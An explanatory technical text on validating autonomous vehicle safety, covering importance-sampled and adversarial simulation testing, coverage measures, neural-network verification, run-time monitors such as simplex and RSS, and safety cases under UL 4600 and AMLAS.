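Suppose the car at the crossing crashes if and only if the road is icy, a lorry hides the pedestrian and the pedestrian runs. If each condition holds in one run in 100, independently of the others, the crash rate is one in a million. Testers can instead make each condition hold in half of the runs, still independently, so that one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash is then weighted by (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million. If 90 of 700 runs end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is 90/700 × 8, or about 1.03, in a million. The 700 runs give a relative standard error of 10% and take less than two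 hours.

The reduction in runs depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes into white lorries once in a million runs, but only when none of the three conditions holds. The true crash rate is now two in a million. The altered runs make this second crash rarer, so the chance of seeing it in 700 runs is less than one in 10,000. The testers would almost certainly report half the true rate and still calculate an error of about 10%. If they saw one such crash, its weight would be 7.8, and their estimate of the crash rate would jump to about 1.1%.

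Corso and colleagues note that the best possible q would produce only failures, in their true proportions. Testers can't construct it because they would need to know the failure rate already. Practical methods start with a rough q and improve it as they find failures.

### Feng and colleagues' speed-up

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to find a good q for motorway traffic. The vehicles around the tested car mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Most moments of driving contain nothing useful for training, so the researchers discarded more than 99% of the time steps and trained on the rest. The work built on *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic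 and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), which found that a few hostile manoeuvres could greatly reduce the distance needed for testing.

In the main experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane motorway. The researchers counted the tests needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%, which is looser than the 10% standard error in the crossing example.

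| Test | Tests with ordinary traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated motorway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

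In the main experiment, the trained traffic caused a crash in 0.32% of tests, about 20,000 times as often as ordinary traffic. The number of tests needed fell by a factor of only about 2,000, because the crashes had unequal weights, which makes an estimate less precise.

The researchers checked the result by running 234 million tests with ordinary traffic, and the crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. But at the rate they report, those tests contained only about 37 crashes. That is enough to rule out a large error in the overall crash rate, but it is weak evidence for their claim that the method also gets each type of crash right.

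The track results are weaker. A real Lincoln drove on the tracks among virtual vehicles, but nobody ran the 25 million comparison tests, which would total 100 million km at 4 km each. The researchers presumably calculated that number from an estimated crash rate, so too low an estimate would overstate the speed-up.

None of these figures includes the simulations needed to train the traffic. Developers can reuse the trained traffic for several cars, since it also worked for a second driving model, where it reduced the testing needed by a factor of about 1,000. Feng and colleagues varied only road layouts and moving vehicles, so their crash rates don't account for weather and many other conditions in an operational design domain.

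Later researchers have paid more attention to where the scenarios come from. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing test cases from a very large collection of recorded human driving. The method aims to keep the selection representative while including high-risk cases, which testers would otherwise have to sample separately.

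Other researchers generate the scenarios with AI. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will develop, so testers can use it as a simulator. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* describes GAIA-1, which in 2023 produced realistic driving video from text or sensor data. UMGen, from 2025, generates the map, the traffic and the car's own movements together. Genesis, from the same year, generates camera video with matching lidar data (distance measurements made with laser light).

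These systems could supply much more varied tests than a person could write. According to the survey, though, broader validation is still under way, and language models can write plausible-sounding scenarios that require physically impossible movements. Rare events are also scarce in the recordings used to train world models. For reweighting, testers also need to know how likely each generated scene is in real traffic. Without that probability, they can use a generated crash to find a fault but not to estimate a failure rate.

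### When a search finds nothing

If three million simulated runs drawn at random from realistic traffic produce no failures, the 3/r rule gives 95% confidence that the simulated failure rate is below about one per million runs. Testers can't apply this rule to a search, because the computer chooses the runs rather than drawing them at random. If a search finds no failures in ten million runs, the car may be safe, or most of the runs may have tested similar, harmless situations.

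The choice of formula matters even for random runs. Corso and colleagues give a general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, that would require about 1.8 trillion failure-free runs to support the same claim. The inequality is correct but very loose for rare events, so testers who used it would do far more runs than they need.

One way to judge a search is to measure how well its runs fill the space of possibilities. Testers lay a grid over the space and calculate:

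coverage = 1 − (average distance from a grid point to the nearest test) / (grid spacing)

Any distance larger than the grid spacing counts as equal to it. Suppose a pedestrian can step out at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, and the grid has a point at every whole second. A hundred tests packed between 4 and 5 seconds score 18%, while 11 tests at the whole seconds score 100%. But if the car crashes only when the pedestrian steps out between 6.3 and 6.6 seconds, those 11 tests miss the crash. With a grid point every half second, the same 11 tests score only 52%.

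Testing every combination of 11 values for each of ten conditions would take about 26 billion runs. If a crash requires each of the ten conditions to fall within a particular tenth of its range, a million evenly spread random tests have only a one in 10,000 chance of causing it. Testers can stop when new runs no longer raise coverage much, but coverage would also level off if the search were stuck.

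Planting known faults in the software is a more direct check on the search. If the search misses several that ought to cause crashes, its failure to find any others is little evidence that none exist. Finding all the planted faults makes that evidence stronger, but only for faults of a similar kind.

### How closely a simulator matches the road

All these results, including those from the test tracks, depend on simulated traffic. If each of the three dangerous conditions at the crossing occurs twice as often in reality as the testers assumed, the true crash rate is eight times their estimate. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

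To check a sensor model, testers can rebuild a recorded drive in the simulator, run the same neural network on the real and simulated images, and compare what it detects. Checking that the images look similar is not enough, because small differences that a person would ignore can change a network's output. The comparison also has to include bad conditions, since a simulated camera may match a real one at noon but not in heavy rain.

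Testers can compare simulated and real traffic by speeds, gaps between vehicles and the frequency of different manoeuvres. Mühlenstädt and Bause found that a vehicle ahead moved out of the lane at an intersection less than a twentieth as often in CARLA as in real scenes. A failure that depends on this manoeuvre would appear far too rarely in ordinary CARLA traffic.

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* presents simulated traffic that its developers believe is the first to be statistically representative of real driving, including the rate, type and severity of crashes. Matching crashes is demanding because a simulator can reproduce normal driving well and still get crashes wrong. But the developers acknowledge that people may drive differently around an automated car. Traffic that matches recordings of human drivers could therefore be unrealistic when used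 to test one.

### Crashes that other vehicles cause

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2025 paper by Changwen Li, Joseph Sifakis and two colleagues, gives the most detailed criticism of these methods. It requires a test method to be effective, meaning that it finds faults quickly, thoroughly and with few resources, and valid, meaning that its verdicts are right. It argues that many methods fall short on one or both.

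A search can easily create a crash that no driver could have avoided. The paper collects counts from studies that examined who caused the simulated crashes.

| Test method | Crashes | Not the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |

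Counting crashes can also exaggerate how many different faults a method has found. Another method, DoppelTest, produced 52 crashes, but only four were distinct. The rest differed from those four only in objects that should not have affected the car.

The opposite error is to pass a car that was only lucky. The paper describes a car joining a main road at the same speed as an approaching vehicle. If the danger zone extends 5 metres either side of the merging point, the vehicles can collide only if their distances from that point differ by at most 10 metres. If both distances are chosen at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that never looks at the other vehicle will pass 81% of tests. The researchers therefore want tests that the car would fail if it did not change speed.

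They also want to exclude tests in which other road users break the rules, which goes too far. The woman in Tempe was crossing away from a crosswalk, and in San Francisco a car driven by a human knocked a pedestrian into the path of Cruise's car. Waymo's simulation of fatal crashes suggests that a car can often prevent a crash that would have been someone else's fault. It would be better to keep these tests and ask whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash.

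### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Testers often assume that a car that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. One study tested this assumption in simulation on eight openly available autopilots. Four consisted of separate modules, and the other four were end-to-end systems, in which a learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. The tests covered merging, changing lanes, and intersections with yield signs or traffic lights.

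For each situation, they calculated the hardest test in which the car could still safely go first. If the car needs 3 seconds to reach the point where the paths cross, and other traffic may drive at 50 km/h, the approaching vehicle must be at least 42 metres away. The car also needs room to stop behind any vehicle ahead. A consistent autopilot that safely goes first when the other vehicle is 42 metres away should also do so when it is 60 metres away.

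Five of the eight autopilots (Apollo, which is modular, and all four end-to-end systems) sometimes crashed or broke a safety rule in an easier test after passing a harder one. In the situations where this happened, it affected between 1.7% and 7.3% of tests. Irrelevant changes could also alter an autopilot's decision. LMDrive, for example, merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away, but when the researchers added a second vehicle at 45 metres, it waited for both.

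Failures were much more common near the boundary between waiting and going. At intersections with yield signs, seven autopilots misjudged this boundary in 48% to 72% of tests. The researchers chose tests near the boundary, so these are not failure rates for ordinary driving.

They also checked whether a car that passed a test from one starting point would pass again when restarted from points along the same run. All eight autopilots failed this check when accelerating, and seven failed it when braking. CARLA's autopilot, for example, crossed safely ahead of another vehicle after starting at 5 metres per second. When the researchers restarted the test from partway through that run, with the same positions and speeds, the autopilot accelerated less and crashed.

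Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30. At that speed, the car travels 26 metres in about 0.95 seconds, so a delay before the brakes reach full force could explain much of the difference, and the autopilot may not be flawed. In that case, the testers' description of the situation is incomplete, because it records position and speed but not how hard the car is already braking. Two tests could then fall in the same cell of a coverage table and have different outcomes.

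*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* concludes that current methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees, and recommends designing autopilots to behave consistently so that a few hard tests can replace many easier ones. The eight autopilots are not the ones used in commercial driverless taxis, so their failure rates may not apply to those taxis. The proposed method has been worked out only for conflicts with a single approaching vehicle, so it does not cover cases such as a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry.

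## Proof and run-time limits in place of testing

A search that finds no crash doesn't rule out crashes in untested cases. Engineers can rely less on testing by proving that a component behaves correctly for every input in a region, or by putting a simple monitor around a component they don't trust and having the monitor take over when necessary.

### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

A network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a statement about a neural network holds for every input in a region. The region is usually a box, in which each input variable has a lower and an upper limit. The verifier calculates limits on each neuron's output in the first layer, uses those to calculate limits for the second layer, and continues until it reaches the network's output.

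For example, neuron A in the small network used earlier has the total x1 − x2, and neuron B has the total x2 − x1. Each neuron outputs its total, or 0 if the total is negative. Suppose a third neuron adds the two outputs, and the sum must never exceed 1.5 while both inputs are between 0 and 1. A and B can each output anything from 0 to 1, so the verifier's first upper limit for the sum is 2, which is too high to prove the rule. The calculation ignores the fact that A and B can never be positive together.

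The verifier can improve the limit by cutting the box into four.

| x1 | x2 | Highest A | Highest B | Limit for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

These four short calculations therefore show that the sum never exceeds 1 across infinitely many inputs. Another method is to treat positive and negative values of A's total as separate cases. Doing this for n neurons can produce up to 2^n cases. A verifier may find an input that breaks the rule, as falsification does, but it can also prove that no such input exists, which falsification cannot.

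### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard example is a set of 45 early prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons of the kind described above and five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft and an intruder. The output is advice to turn or, if there is no conflict, to carry on.

A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2^300 cases to check, a 91-digit number. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of this work by splitting a neuron into two cases only when the calculation could not continue otherwise. Earlier specialised tools had managed about 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. Reluplex proved, for example, that a network would always report no conflict if the intruder aircraft was far enough away, and would never report this if the aircraft was close and on a collision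 course.

These results are much stronger than any number of passed tests, but they concern only the networks. The proofs assume that the sensor readings are correct. They also don't show that an aircraft following the advice will miss the intruder, which depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst case.

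### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

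That percentage depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of them came from a set built around a single network that classifies sentences and has about 4,000 parameters. The image networks vary widely in size.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two vision transformers for small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Generator and checker of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
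| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

The size of a network is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. VGG-16 is a large network, but some of its verification problems change only one pixel. The vision transformers use a newer design that is harder to verify, so their makers kept them small, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary photographs correctly. A proof must show that their classification stays the same when every colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

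A driverless car would need far larger boxes. For greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, a box that lets each pixel move one shade up or down contains three values per pixel. The number of such boxes needed to fill the space of all images has more than 19,000 digits. Most of those images are meaningless noise, but the useful ones are also far apart. Changing each pixel by one shade does not turn an image of an empty road into an image of a person in a wheelchair.

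One way around this is to use two networks, as in the road-image problem. The first generates an image of a vehicle ahead from a stated distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and the second estimates the distance from the image. The verifier can then vary the distance itself instead of individual pixels, so it has only five inputs to consider, and the proof covers changes that matter to a driver. But the proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover snow if the generator never produces images with snow.

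Verifiers also give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and a tool with a late programming error had 955. Even a correct proof may assume exact arithmetic, but the computer in a car rounds every result, so an output very close to a limit can fall on the wrong side of it. Ladner and colleagues would like tools to eventually provide proofs that another program can check.

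### When tests can cover the gaps between them

Testers can sometimes cover a continuous range without analysing the network at all. They need to know that the safety margin c(x), such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian, changes by at most L for each unit of a parameter x:

|c(x) − c(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

Lipschitz continuity means that there is a limit on how fast a quantity can change. Suppose a pedestrian may step out at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, and the margin changes by at most 4 metres per second of delay. Testers try every whole second and find a smallest margin of 1.5 metres. Every other moment is within half a second of a test, so the margin there could be up to 2 metres lower, and a crash is still possible.

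They then test every half second, and the smallest margin falls to 1.2 metres. Now every moment is within a quarter of a second of a test, so the margin can be at most 1 metre lower than the nearest result. It is therefore at least 0.2 metres throughout, and 21 tests have covered the whole range. In general, if m is the smallest margin in the tests, their spacing h must satisfy:

h < 2m / L

In the previous section, 11 tests at whole seconds missed a crash that happened only between 6.3 and 6.6 seconds. With L = 4, a margin that is zero at 6.3 and 6.6 seconds can be no more than 1.2 metres at 6 seconds and 1.6 metres at 7 seconds. Those margins are too small to rule out a crash in between, so the testers would know where to add tests.

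This also makes it meaningful to say what share of a continuous space the tests have covered. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving each test a "coverage volume" and counting how much of the ODD the safe tests fill. The paper assumes that someone will settle the size of that volume. Under the bounded-change assumption, a test with margin m covers a distance of m/L on either side, so a test that barely avoids a crash covers very little.

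Hungar, in *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, applies the general idea to driving, starting from a finite list of logical scenarios. He makes assumptions about how the driving system works internally and how to express the danger of a situation mathematically, and uses them to derive a rule for when the tests are sufficient. A computer then explores the scenarios' parameters until the tests satisfy the rule. He says the procedure is still being implemented and tested, so it is a proposal without results on a real driving system. Any guarantee of this kind applies to the simulator and may not hold on the road.

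One obstacle to testing is that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Testing every combination of 21 values for each of the ten conditions at the crossing would take about 17 trillion tests, or 5 million years at ten seconds each. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes the same exponential growth for methods that divide a system's possible states into a grid.

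Justifying the value of L is harder. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, a paper on tuning vehicle controllers, suggests estimating L from simulation data or a sensitivity analysis. But the largest rate of change seen between tests is only a lower limit on L. The argument has to rule out sudden drops between tests, which would not appear in the data.

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) argues that the assumption is fairly general because many physical quantities change continuously. That is reasonable for the distance between two moving vehicles, but much less so for a car's decisions. If a vision network reports a pedestrian only when it is at least 70% confident, a tiny change in the light can lower its confidence from 70.1% to 69.9%. The car then no longer brakes, and the margin jumps from several metres to zero.

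With hand-written rules, testers can find the points where decisions change and apply the argument separately on each side. Nobody has a list of those points for a learned network. The network's raw outputs have a finite L, but if each of 20 layers could double a difference, the limit would be about a million times the original difference, which is too large to be useful for planning tests. Some systems also don't repeat their results, and no value of L works if the same test can end in a crash one day and a safe stop the next. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes end-to-end autopilots as less deterministic than modular ones.

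### A simple monitor around a complex controller

Engineers can instead accept that they cannot verify the learned component and limit what it can do. The simplex architecture does this with four parts, which work together many times a second:

1. The complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after that action.
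3. If so, the switch passes the action on. If not, it hands control to the fallback.
4. The fallback, a simple controller that engineers can verify, brings the system to a safe state.

The monitor has to act before the situation becomes unsafe. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second towards a stationary object, and its fallback can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car covers another metre between checks. With 10.5 metres left, the fallback could still stop the car in time, but by the next check only 9.5 metres would remain. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at any check where less than 11 metres remain, and earlier if the brakes respond slowly or the controller might accelerate.

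Developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof for the monitor, as long as the monitor, the switch, the fallback and the assumptions behind them stay the same. This is a large advantage over testing the network itself, because retraining may invalidate every earlier test result.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A monitor for a car needs an exact rule for when to intervene. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The authors worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems. The rule for following another car gives the smallest safe gap:

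d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at no less than b. The car ahead brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the car behind covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and another 55.1 metres while braking. The car ahead stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 metres.

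In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) explains that RSS aims to guarantee, as a mathematical theorem, that following its rules prevents collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS in a theorem prover, proved the absence of collisions in the direction of travel, and translated the model into code in a way that preserves the proof.

The theorem's guarantee is only as reliable as the values put into it. If worn brakes slow the car behind at 3 metres per second squared instead of 4, it needs a gap of 58.8 metres. With a gap of 40.4 metres, it would hit the stopped car at about 38 km/h. Very cautious values reduce this risk, but they also make the car leave gaps that other drivers will move into.

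### Why ordinary coverage works for the monitor

A monitor like this is conventional software, with explicit requirements and a formula that supplies a test oracle. In the example above, the monitor must intervene at a gap of 40.3 metres but need not at 40.5. If a programmer used b instead of B for the car ahead, the calculated gap would be 15.4 metres, and a test at 30 metres would expose the mistake.

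Code coverage also becomes informative again. Suppose the monitor calls for braking if "the gap is too short or the sensor data are out of date, and the car is moving". This decision has the same form as the braking rule used earlier, so the same four tests satisfy MC/DC.

Aviation has a standard for this approach, F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. The first version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), applied only to unmanned aircraft. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) covers aircraft systems more broadly and describes how to combine run-time assurance, the standard's term for such protection, with functions not built to traditional aerospace standards.

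The protective components get no such exemption. ASTM requires them to meet the design assurance level that a safety assessment assigns. If they are all that prevents a catastrophic failure, their software would normally need the full set of tests for level A, including MC/DC. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a neural network in this architecture may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture stops that behavior from affecting safety. This holds only for dangers the monitor can detect and the fallback can handle.

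### Shared perception and unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that applies the RSS formula needs the other vehicle's position and speed. If it gets them from the same neural network as the main controller, and the network fails to detect the vehicle, the monitor has no gap to check and will not intervene, even if tests cover all of its code.

Separate sensors and simpler detection reduce this risk. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the car's separate emergency braking system usually prevented the collision. But separate systems can fail together, for instance when fog blinds both cameras. Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming that two programs fail independently applies here too.

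Another option is a monitor that detects when an image is unlike the training data and the network may be unreliable. Results depend heavily on the method. For example, Kim and colleagues' surprise measure distinguished one type of manipulated digit from ordinary ones either almost perfectly or worse than guessing, depending on the network layer used.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2018), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested two methods of detecting unfamiliar images on a network trained with small photographs of ten kinds of object. With each method set to accept 95% of familiar images, the basic one also accepted 34.7% of images from a different collection, while their improved one accepted 4.3%. They had tuned the improved method with some of the unfamiliar images, which a developer could not do for kinds of input nobody has seen.

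Even the better result would be hard to use in a car. At ten images a second, a detector that rejects 5% of familiar images raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. Developers could require several alarms in a row, but consecutive video images are so similar that the errors would often repeat, and waiting leaves less time to brake. They could also make the detector less sensitive, but it would then accept more unfamiliar images.

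A system can also make a mistake on a familiar input. Waymo's cars often met school buses, so a detector of unfamiliar images might well not have flagged anything when the cars drove on too early. A monitor for following distance would not have helped either, because no collision was imminent. Preventing the mistake would have required a separate rule about stopped school buses, which someone would have had to think of beforehand.

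### Needless interventions and missing safe states

False alarms matter for simpler monitors too. A monitor that makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks intervenes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. If it brakes hard each time, the car behind may hit the vehicle. Delaying the brakes to filter out false alarms, as Uber did, is also dangerous because it delays braking when the hazard is real. Developers therefore need to measure both needless interventions in ordinary driving and missed dangers, and coverage of the monitor's code doesn't measure either.

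The fallback also needs a safe state to reach. A courier robot on an empty pavement can usually stop safely. A car that stops in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing may be in more danger than before, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. Its fallback has to keep it flying and find somewhere to land, which may require much of the perception and planning that the monitor was supposed to make less critical.

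Where a safe state exists, it can depend on what has just happened, as when a Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it. Testers could have covered every line of a simple pull-over routine without testing that case, so they still need situation coverage to decide when the fallback is safe to use.

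## Safety cases

To decide whether to release the car, engineers have to combine the answers to three separate questions: whether a fallback is safe to use, whether a proof's assumptions hold, and whether the tests covered the right situations. They do this with a safety case, which sets out the reasoning from each piece of evidence to the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

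A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car detects pedestrians at the crossing in time to stop". Evidence includes test results, proofs and driving records. The argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one.

*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) credits Kelly with developing the modern form of the safety case in the late 1990s. Many teams draw their cases as a tree of boxes in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation, which includes boxes for assumptions and context. Others write them in ordinary prose. Unless developers write down why they believe their system is safe, nobody else can examine their reasons.

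A defeater is a doubt that, if justified, would undo a claim or the support for it. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University distinguish three kinds in a method they call eliminative argumentation. Suppose the evidence for the claim about pedestrians is that the network found 99% of the pedestrians in 10,000 test images.

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording in which the car missed someone.
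- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The people who labelled the images may have overlooked the same half-hidden pedestrians as the network.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why sound evidence may not be enough. All the images may date from summer.

The team can answer a doubt with more evidence, narrow the claim (to summer, for example) or record the doubt as a remaining risk. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a systematic way to characterise and manage these doubts.

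### A safety case for the crossing

Suppose the top claim is that the driverless car injures someone at most once in 10 million passages through crossings without signals. Someone has to justify that limit before the argument starts. A short case might then have these parts:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: the car detects everyone on or near the crossing in time | Results on images kept out of training, reported for each combination of conditions | No image shows a person in a wheelchair |
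| Behaviour: if the detections are correct, the car goes first only when that is safe | Simulated tests, a search for crashes, a proof of the braking rule | Simulated pedestrians never hesitate |
| Fallback: if something fails, the car reaches a safe state | Tests with planted faults, MC/DC of the monitor's code | A person may be under the car when it pulls over |

The argument is that a car will rarely injure anyone if it detects people, acts correctly on what it detects and copes with failures. The Tempe crash shows a gap in this. Uber's car detected the woman in time and might have braked correctly if it had classified her correctly and consistently, so the claims about perception and behaviour could both have been true. Neither claim covers what the car does when its classification keeps changing. The case therefore needs another sub-claim, that the car behaves safely despite its actual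 perception errors. Developers could support it by adding recorded detection errors to the simulated tests.

Driving could support the top claim directly, but by the 3/r rule that would take about 30 million passages without an injury, so the developers have to rely on the sub-claims before release. After release, the driving record can strengthen the case or expose a mistake in it.

### Where a coverage figure enters

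Part of the evidence on behaviour might be that the car passed 24 simulated tests, which cover all 720 pairs of values from the ten conditions. This 100% coverage means only that the tests included every pair. Several other claims have to hold before it provides much evidence of safety.

| Further claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| A pass means that the car behaved safely | The test oracle rejects unsafe runs that testers planted |
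| Failures don't need three or more conditions at once | Counts of the conditions behind known failures |
| The ten conditions and their values are the right ones | Accident records, hazard analysis, repeated tests of the same combination |
| The simulator matches the road closely enough | Recorded drives rebuilt in the simulator |

The claim that the list contains the right conditions is a uniformity hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the car will handle two situations alike if all ten conditions have the same values in both. The coverage figure cannot support this assumption, because the figure is calculated from that same list.

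Testers can try to disprove it, though. They can repeat a combination while varying everything the table leaves out, such as the colour of the lorry. If the car passes some runs and fails others, a condition is missing or a range is too wide. They can also collect failures found without the list, through road driving or a search, and check what each depended on. If 15 of 100 depended on something the table omits, the testers know what to add. If none did, the 3/r rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of failures depend on an omitted condition, provided the 100 are typical of failures in use.

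### UL 4600 and its missing pass mark

UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), was based on requiring a safety case. The third and current edition, from March 2023, added driverless lorries to the scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

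The standard contains long lists of prompts, which are topics for developers to consider when they write the case. The scope statement in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes its requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient". According to the same statement, the lists are not exhaustive, and design teams should add whatever else matters for their vehicle and its ODD.

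UL 4600 requires developers to justify the tests they chose but sets no minimum coverage, such as 95% of a catalogue of scenarios. Philip Koopman, who worked with Underwriters Laboratories to develop the standard, told the organisation that the safety case approach is flexible enough not to overly constrain a fast-changing technology. *Situation hyperspace* (2020), a University of York post by Zaid Tahir, says that the standard cannot be fully prescriptive, so each developer still has to build a safety case for its own vehicle. Tahir proposes reporting situation coverage together with the car's pass rate as part of the evidence.

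A universal pass mark would mean little while developers choose their own lists, because they could reach any target by making their lists coarser. But without one, two companies can both follow the standard after very different amounts of testing, and a customer who knows only that they followed it can't tell which tested more.

The prompts partly make up for this because people outside the project wrote them and may have included something the design team forgot. But the prompts are also a set of items to cover, so a team can address every one and still overlook a hazard that none of them mentions.

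### AMLAS for learned components

The University of York has published two methods that describe in more detail what such a case should contain. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers the learned component. Its six stages are defining the component's role in the system's safety, setting requirements, preparing data, training, testing, and installing the component in the vehicle. Each stage includes a template for part of the argument.

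One of their examples is a network that detects pedestrians at a crossing. The requirements become more specific at each step:

1. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to it, in their correct positions.
2. The box that the network draws around a person must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person.
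3. The network must place the person within 5 pixels of the true position, and identify whether anyone is present with an accuracy of at least 93%.
4. It must do so in the defined range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

Every step needs a justification. Suppose 93% means that the network misses a person in 7% of images. If the misses were independent, the network would miss the same person in five consecutive images only about once in 600,000 attempts. But if the network misses someone in one image because of a dark coat, it will probably miss them in the next one too. The case therefore needs evidence about how long such misses last, which an accuracy figure for single images does not provide.

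In AMLAS, developers consider coverage when they check their data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs. Combining the signs with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Developers should find the combinations missing from their data and explain why each gap is acceptable. The guidance also requires the final test evidence to show coverage of the relevant conditions and their combinations. It mentions neuron coverage as a possible source of evidence, but cautions that neuron coverage is not strictly analogous to conventional code coverage.

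Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) require less of the final tests in a later paper on the method, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. They say that the test data need not be complete and should contain more than the usual share of difficult cases. They think complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems, so developers should add other evidence, such as formal proofs. Developers must still support a separate claim that the test data are sufficient.

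Their worked example, a detector for road signs, also shows how a check can easily fall short of its requirement. Six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, have 21 values in total and form 1,728 combinations. The requirement is to have data for every combination that can occur. The reported check found too few images with heavy rain, and the remedy was to add artificial ones. This fills a gap in one value but doesn't show that the data include heavy rain together with glare and a damaged sign, so a real safety case would have to count the combinations.

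Paterson and colleagues also report a hazard that appeared only in use. A system for diagnosing prostate cancer could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. A test oracle that checked only the diagnosis would have accepted the result. The original hazard analysis had not included this hazard, so the team revisited the analysis.

### SACE for the whole system

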